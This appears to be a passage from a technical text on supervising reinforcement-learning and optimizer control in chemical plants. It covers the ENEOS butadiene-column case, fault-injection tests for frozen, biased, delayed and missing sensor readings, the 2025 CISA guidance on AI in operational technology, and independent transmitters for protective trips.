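Learned optimizers with written fallback rules were in use elsewhere before they reached chemical plants. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres, after an earlier version had only advised the operators. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. It discarded low-confidence actions, the local control system checked the rest against the operators' limits, and operators could take over at any time. DeepMind later worked with the equipment maker Trane on commercial buildings, and in 2022 the team reported energy savings of 9% and 13% in live tests at two sites.

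The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, is the best-documented long-running case in a chemical plant. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning program now makes these adjustments. It sets the valves directly, so there is even less equipment between its output and the process than with an optimizer that writes setpoints.

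The companies introduced it in stages:

1. They trained the program on a simulator of the plant.
2. They checked its behaviour on past operating data, including how it responded when problems had occurred, and then on live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
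4. The program then controlled the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it at any time.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the reinforcement learning program ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Operators were uneasy at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop it. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the program after almost a year of further testing. The program has been in use for more than four years, and the plant reports about 40% less steam use than under manual control.

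Yokogawa sells the program. It also wrote or co-wrote three of these four accounts and sponsored the fourth, the 2026 article in Control Global. No independent group appears to have checked the figures, though they may well be right.

None of the four accounts explains how the program handles a bad measurement. Yokogawa mentions planned responses to a malfunction of the AI system, but a program can work correctly and still act on a frozen level reading. As a fallback, the staff Yokogawa interviewed would stop the program and return to normal DCS operation, which on this column presumably means adjusting the valves by hand again. This fallback depends on someone or something first noticing that the reading is wrong.

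Six months of human review may not test this either. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators could have compared about 17,000 recommendations with their own judgement, which is a good test of decisions based on correct readings. But if the level reading had been wrong, the operators would have seen the same wrong number and could have approved the wrong move. The plant's manager reports four years without model-related problems, which is encouraging, but the accounts don't include the number of instrument faults in that time.

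### Testing with injected faults

Engineers can test the rules by adding faults to the readings, because waiting for faults to happen naturally is slow and leaves the most dangerous ones untested. The tests for the example column cover four basic types of fault.

| Fault | What engineers inject | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Tray temperature 4 °C low, first suddenly and then growing by 0.5 °C a week | The software stops cuts in reflux within one cycle of the sudden fault, and the true pentanes stay below 1.0 mol% during the drift |
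| Freeze | Pressure drop held for 40 minutes at 22.0 kPa and then at 26.5 kPa, with good status and current timestamps | The true pressure drop stays below 28 kPa |
| Dropout | No pressure drop for 15 minutes, and two missing laboratory results | The feed doesn't rise during the gap, and the pentane target falls as planned |
| Delay | Pressure drop 10 minutes late, first with its original timestamps and then with new ones | The true pressure drop stays below 28 kPa both times |

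The delay test can expose a gap in the heartbeat check. If the whole path runs 10 minutes late, the counter still changes in every cycle, so the check passes. In those 10 minutes, the true pressure drop can rise by 3 kPa, the entire margin before flooding. If the DCS sends its clock time instead of a counter, the optimizer can detect the delay by comparing that time with its own clock.

The freeze test needs both starting values because a fault near the limit is harder to detect. At 22.0 kPa, two feed increases of 2 t/h should raise the reading by 3 kPa, about seven times the normal noise in the difference between two readings. At 26.5 kPa, the optimizer has only 0.5 kPa of room, so it raises the feed by 0.67 t/h each time. Two such increases should raise the reading by 1.0 kPa, or 2.4 times the noise. A rule that stops feed increases when the reading doesn't rise would wrongly stop them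 there about 1% of the time on a healthy column.

Faults from the plant's own records are worth adding to the tests. Mohamed found a period of about two days in which three heat-exchanger thermometers read 0 °C although the real temperatures were above 100 °C. A calculation that used these readings put the column's steam demand at zero.

The tests should go through four stages, because each can reveal problems that the others miss.

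| Stage | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Detection of injected faults, and false fallbacks over months of operation | The plant's response to a wrong move |
| Simulation | Whole sequences from fault to limit violation, including dangerous ones | Errors in the simulator and the behaviour of the real gateway |
| Advisory use | False fallbacks on live data, and real status codes, timestamps and broken links | The effects of the optimizer's own moves |
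| Limited closed loop | The complete system on the real column | Large faults and rare conditions |

Replay can make detection look too easy, because the optimizer's moves can't hide the fault there as they did in the thermocouple example. Only tests on the simulator or the real column can show whether the software detects the fault before the moves hide it.

For the last stage, engineers could restrict the feed to 98–102 t/h. Even at 102 t/h, the pressure drop is only 23.5 kPa in the example, so a frozen reading can't lead the optimizer to flood the column under those conditions. They should add the fault only to the values the optimizer receives, so operators and the DCS still have the true readings and can end the test if the real pressure drop reaches, say, 25 kPa. If the tests succeed, engineers can widen the range in steps.

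Three measurements are enough to compare one set of rules with another.

*Detection time* should be measured from when the fault begins, even if the fault is still small. The slowest detection matters more than the average, and the results should include faults that the software missed. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of faults of a given kind, the software must detect 59 out of 59 independent faults of that kind. Running that many tests is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a plant.

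*Worst limit violation* must be calculated from the true values, because the measured values would show no violation during the thermocouple fault. Both the size and the duration of a violation matter, so a result might be "1.15 mol% of pentanes for 3 hours".

Measuring the rate of *false fallbacks* requires long periods without known faults. If none occur in 90 days, the true rate could still be as high as one a month, at 95% confidence. The count should include brief fallbacks that end by themselves, because operators notice them too.

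Engineers should repeat the relevant tests after retraining the optimizer or a soft sensor, and after any gateway change, because any of these can alter what a reading means or when it arrives.

### The joint government guidance

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on AI in operational technology, their term for computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) takes its short name from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which led the list of authors. It is voluntary and imposes no legal requirements. These are its main recommendations for doubtful feedback:

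- Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Plants should set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when its outputs fall below performance or safety levels.
- Plants should limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.
- Tests should begin on equipment built for testing, continue on more realistic systems outside production, and reach the live plant only after that.
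- Plants should log the AI system's inputs and outputs and know in which states it can fail.
- Existing safety procedures should cover the new ways of failing, including how to bypass or replace the AI system.

CISA also warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. If the fallback is manual control, operators therefore need to practice it regularly. On the example column, they could run one shift a month without the optimizer.

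The advice on human involvement is hard to apply literally to an optimizer that writes setpoints 288 times a day, because operators who had to approve every move would soon approve them without checking. CISA suggests using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in. In the example column, the optimizer could make small moves automatically but need an operator's approval when a move would raise the feed above 106 t/h or when two pressure-drop transmitters disagree.

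The guidance gives no numbers for its thresholds and doesn't explain how to tell a wrong reading from a right one. A plant whose thresholds apply only to the optimizer's outputs could follow all of the guidance and still flood the column because of a reading frozen at 22 kPa.

### Separate instruments for protective trips

Protective trips are interlocks that shut equipment down at a hard limit, whatever the optimizer or the operators are doing. The ENEOS plant relied on such protection, and its manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". A second barrier is much less useful if it relies on the same instrument as the model.

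Suppose the example column has a trip that cuts the steam at a pressure drop of 35 kPa, and that the trip and the optimizer share one transmitter. If the transmitter freezes at 22 kPa, the optimizer pushes the column into flooding, and the trip doesn't cut the steam because it receives the same 22 kPa reading.

Giving the trip its own transmitter can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the optimizer's transmitter freezes in this way once in ten years and no other check detects it. If the trip shares that transmitter, there is one flood without a trip every ten years. If the trip has its own transmitter, which is out of order 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, there is one such flood every thousand years.

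That calculation holds only if the two transmitters fail independently, so they need separate connections and impulse lines, like the redundant transmitters described earlier. The trip also needs its own input card and logic, and its signal shouldn't pass through the optimizer's gateway. Using a different kind of measurement also helps protect against faults that affect every transmitter of the same type.

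The optimizer may compare its own reading with a copy of the trip's, as long as nothing it does can affect the trip. But it shouldn't use the copy as a substitute when its own transmitter fails. It would then be relying on the trip's transmitter while pushing the column towards its limit, and a single fault in that transmitter could again cause the flood and disable the trip.
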